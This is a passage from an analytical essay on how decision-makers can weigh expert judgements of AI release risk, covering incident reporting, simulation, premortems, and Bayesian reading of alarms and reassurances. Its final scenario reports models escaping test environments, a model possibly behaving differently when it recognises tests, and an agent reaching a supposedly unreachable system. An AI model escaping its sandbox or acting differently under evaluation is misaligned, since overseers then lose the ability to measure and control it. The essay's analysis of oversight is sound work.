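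The case for sharing near misses rests mainly on other industries. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal to follow aviation in keeping reports separate from legal liability, so that people who report a mistake don't incriminate themselves, and in having an independent body investigate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations also need a routine for turning each report into new tests and instructions. Without one, reports may not improve anybody's judgement.

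Present rules fall well short of this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that, according to state officials, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information about 24 countries and found fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30% of them. In the United States, a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. American agencies published guidance on preparing for incidents soon afterwards, but it is voluntary.

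Even with better reporting, the feedback would be selective, because people can't report incidents they don't notice. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* notes that companies can run a model hundreds of thousands of times, so even a small failure rate produces tens of thousands of incidents. A useful report therefore gives the number of runs and explains what the model was trying to do. It should also state what luck or safeguard prevented the harm, since people who hear only that nothing happened tend to relax.

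### Simulated outcomes

Experts can also gain experience from computer-simulated cases. Suppose 1% of engines have a fault, and a warning light comes on in 90% of faulty engines and 10% of sound ones. Many people who read this description think an engine with its light on is probably faulty. Someone who watches a simulation of 1,000 engines, one after another, will see the light come on about 108 times, and only about nine of those engines will have a fault.

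*Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) compared learning from simulated outcomes with learning from a description. *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes* (Soyer) reports two experiments. In one, people worked on seven well-known probability puzzles, and in the other, they used a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. Even people with little knowledge of statistics drew accurate conclusions after seeing simulated outcomes, and many preferred learning this way.

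A minister could use the method to understand what a 2% risk per release means over 20 releases. But the simulation has to run long enough. Someone who stops after 100 cases has a 90% chance of not seeing an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and may conclude that it doesn't happen.

Simulation provides fast feedback and many cases, but it can't supply valid cues, because the outcomes follow from the programmer's assumptions. If the programmer enters a risk of 2% when the true risk is 20%, thousands of simulated releases will make the user more confident in the wrong figure.

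### Asking for the judgement in a better way

Some errors come from how an organisation asks its experts for a judgement. Staff who doubt a plan often stop saying so once their organisation has committed to it, and Klein's "premortem" gives them a chance to speak up. The team describes the plan, then its members imagine that it has gone ahead and been a disaster, and take two minutes to write down all the reasons it failed. A facilitator goes round the table collecting the reasons, starting with the leader, which presumably shows everyone else that criticism is safe.

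Kahneman and Klein both recommend the premortem, although they usually disagree about formal procedures. They cite research showing that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain, but they cite no test of whether premortems lead to better decisions. A longer list of dangers doesn't make an estimate more accurate. Imagining a disaster in detail may make it seem more likely than it is, as naming a specific cause may have done in the survey of AI researchers. A team also can't list a danger that none of its members has thought of, so the designers of Castle Bravo might have listed many dangers without including lithium-7.

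The premortem is therefore better for finding things to check than for revising a probability. Before a cybersecurity test, for example, somebody might write "our partner left the internet connected", which an engineer could check within minutes.

Kahneman's method deals with a different error, the tendency for one strong impression to influence every other judgement. After his failure with the log and the wall, he designed a new interview for Israeli army recruits, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Interviewers asked factual questions about each recruit's life and scored six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, from 1 to 5. They had to score each trait before moving on to the next. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots, so he let them keep one intuitive judgement. After scoring all six traits, they closed their eyes, imagined the recruit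 as a soldier and gave an overall score.

Some months later, commanders' ratings showed that the total of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interview had, though far from perfectly. The score that interviewers gave with their eyes closed did about as well as the total. The overall impression, which had been almost useless when it came first, became useful once the interviewers had collected and scored the facts.

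This was one interview in one army, and Kahneman changed the questions, the scoring and the order at once, so we can't tell which change helped most. For the method to work, the recruits' lives also had to contain some information about how they would perform, and commanders could observe that performance within months. Neither is true of AI catastrophe, so the method might make experts' judgements about it more consistent without making them more accurate.

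Scoring the parts of a judgement before judging the whole works better for narrow judgements than for broad ones. Before a release, reviewers could separately score how well the tests cover the model's likely uses, how much its monitors would catch and how quickly staff could withdraw it. They would base each score on facts chosen in advance, and only then write down an overall probability. They should do this privately, before any discussion, so that nobody's figure influences anyone else's.

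### Why a warning can count for more than a reassurance

How far an expert's answer should move a decision depends on how often the expert raises an alarm when there is danger and how often they raise one when there is none. In an invented example, 2% of 10,000 releases are dangerous. The expert raises an alarm for 20% of the dangerous releases and 5% of the safe ones, and gives a reassurance for the rest.

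| Expert's answer | Dangerous releases | Safe releases | Chance that the release is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 490 | 40 of 530, or 7.5% |
| Reassurance | 160 | 9,310 | 160 of 9,470, or 1.7% |
| Before the expert answers | 200 | 9,800 | 200 of 10,000, or 2% |

An alarm from this expert almost quadruples the estimated risk. The expert raises an alarm about 20% of dangerous releases and 5% of safe ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 4. A reassurance hardly changes the estimate, because the expert gives one for 80% of dangerous releases and 95% of safe ones, which multiplies the odds by only 0.84.

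Counting correct answers would hide the expert's value. The expert is right on 93.5% of the releases, while someone who called every release safe would be right on 98% but would never give a warning.

The pattern reverses for an expert who is very hard to satisfy. If the expert raises an alarm about 98% of dangerous releases and 60% of safe ones, an alarm increases the estimated risk only from 2% to 3.2%, because most safe releases also set one off. A reassurance lowers it to 0.1%. Listeners learn nothing from another warning by a critic who warns about every release, but they should take notice if that critic ever calls one safe. If a developer's employee has good reasons to keep quiet but warns against a release anyway, the warning may deserve more attention than the same person's approval would.

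If an expert raises alarms equally often about dangerous and safe releases, their alarm leaves the estimated risk at 2%. If a reassuring expert turns out to have no skill, that is a reason to return to the estimate from before the reassurance, not to go above it.

Heeding every alarm could delay many useful products, because in the example there are about 12 false alarms for every true one. If a delay always removed the danger, delaying after an alarm would be worthwhile only if preventing one dangerous release was worth more than about 13 delays (530 ÷ 40). That is easy to accept if the danger is a pandemic, but not if it is a minor harm such as rude emails. Delaying after a reassurance would be worthwhile only if preventing one dangerous release was worth more than about 59 delays.

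Sometimes the two answers lead to the same decision. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance. On that view, the government should already be taking precautions at 1.7%, even without an alarm.

An alarm can also justify a smaller step than a long delay, such as a second review. If another expert with the same rates independently raises an alarm, the risk rises to about 25%. If the second expert is reassuring, the risk falls only to 6.4%, because reassurances from such experts are weak evidence. A manager who seeks a second opinion and stops at the first reassuring one therefore has little reason to dismiss the warning. Ten reassurances would lower the original 2% risk to about 0.4%, but only if they were independent.

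Doing this calculation properly requires knowing the two alarm rates, and practice cases are the best way to measure them. The cases need to include sound models as well as faulty ones, because an expert can only raise a false alarm about a sound model. Measuring the rates precisely also takes many models. If an expert flagged 20 of 100 faulty models and 5 of 100 sound ones, the ratio between the true rates could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 10. The risk after an alarm could then be between 3% and 17%, even if real faults resembled the planted ones.

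Nobody has measured either rate for catastrophe, but the calculation can still show what a listener is assuming. Anyone who lowers an estimate from 2% to 1% after an expert's reassurance is assuming that the expert would have raised the alarm about at least half of all dangerous releases. The listener can ask the expert what supports that assumption.

### Reading "our experts judge the risk of this release to be low"

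A board member hears this statement from an imaginary developer that wants to release a new model. She can't check a verdict on everything at once, so she asks what "the risk" includes. It covers ordinary faults, attacks on the safeguards, harmful actions that the model's tests did not reveal, and catastrophe. She asks the company's 12 experts to write down a probability for each, without consulting one another.

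She then asks what signs they relied on. For ordinary faults, they can point to the results of similar models with similar customers, and for the safeguards, they have a list of weaknesses that attackers have used before. For hidden harmful behaviour, they tell her that the model tried to escape from its test environment in only 1.5% of runs. Asianet Newsable reports the same rate for Claude Opus 5.5, in adversarial tests that it could not complete without escaping. The board member asks whether her company's tests were like that. If they were, 1.5% does not estimate how often customers will see such behaviour, and a model that recognised the tests might have behaved differently in them. For catastrophe, the experts have an argument but no signs whose meaning anyone has checked.

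Their feedback varies just as much. Customers report ordinary faults within days. Hired attackers spent three weeks on the safeguards and found two holes. Engineers have closed both, but nobody knows how many are left. Staff believe that no earlier model escaped from a test, but they haven't searched the old records, so the board member asks them to do so before the release.

She also asks for the experts' past forecasts. In 300 forecasts, they gave a fault a 5% chance of appearing, and the fault appeared in 24 of them (8%), so she can read their "5%" as 8%. They have kept no forecasts about safeguards or hidden behaviour. Forecasters in the wider field have underestimated AI's abilities more often than they have overestimated them. Since part of the experts' case is that the model is too weak to plan an attack without help, she asks whether they would still call the risk low if the model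 turned out to be as capable as they expect its successor to be. Two of them say no.

All 12 experts had accepted the word "low", but their private estimates of catastrophe run from 1 in 100,000 to 2%. When she asks again two weeks later in a different form, one expert who wrote 1% gives 1 in 5,000. She stops treating their agreement as evidence, and doesn't replace it with an average, which would look more precise than the estimates behind it.

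Nobody at the company can show that they are calibrated about catastrophe, so she examines the experts' argument that the model could not get past the company's controls. She asks how often their arguments about controls have failed, and learns that one failed in the spring, when an agent reached a system they had called unreachable. She won't accept a figure like one in a million from a team with that record, but she can't work out the right figure from a single failure.

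The company has tested the experts on practice models with planted faults. As a group, they flagged 20% of the faulty models and 5% of the sound ones. If she had put the chance of serious hidden misbehaviour at 2% beforehand, their reassurance should lower her estimate to about 1.7%. If they had flagged the model, she would have asked for a delay and a second review.

The search of the old records finds no escapes. She votes to release the model to 1,000 customers, with monitoring that the product team can't switch off and a written list of events that would lead the company to withdraw it. She also asks for a new statement in the minutes: the experts expect slightly more ordinary faults than they first forecast; three weeks of attacks on the safeguards uncovered two holes, which are now closed; the reviewers would probably miss most hidden misbehaviour; and the company has no reliable estimate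 of the chance of a catastrophe.
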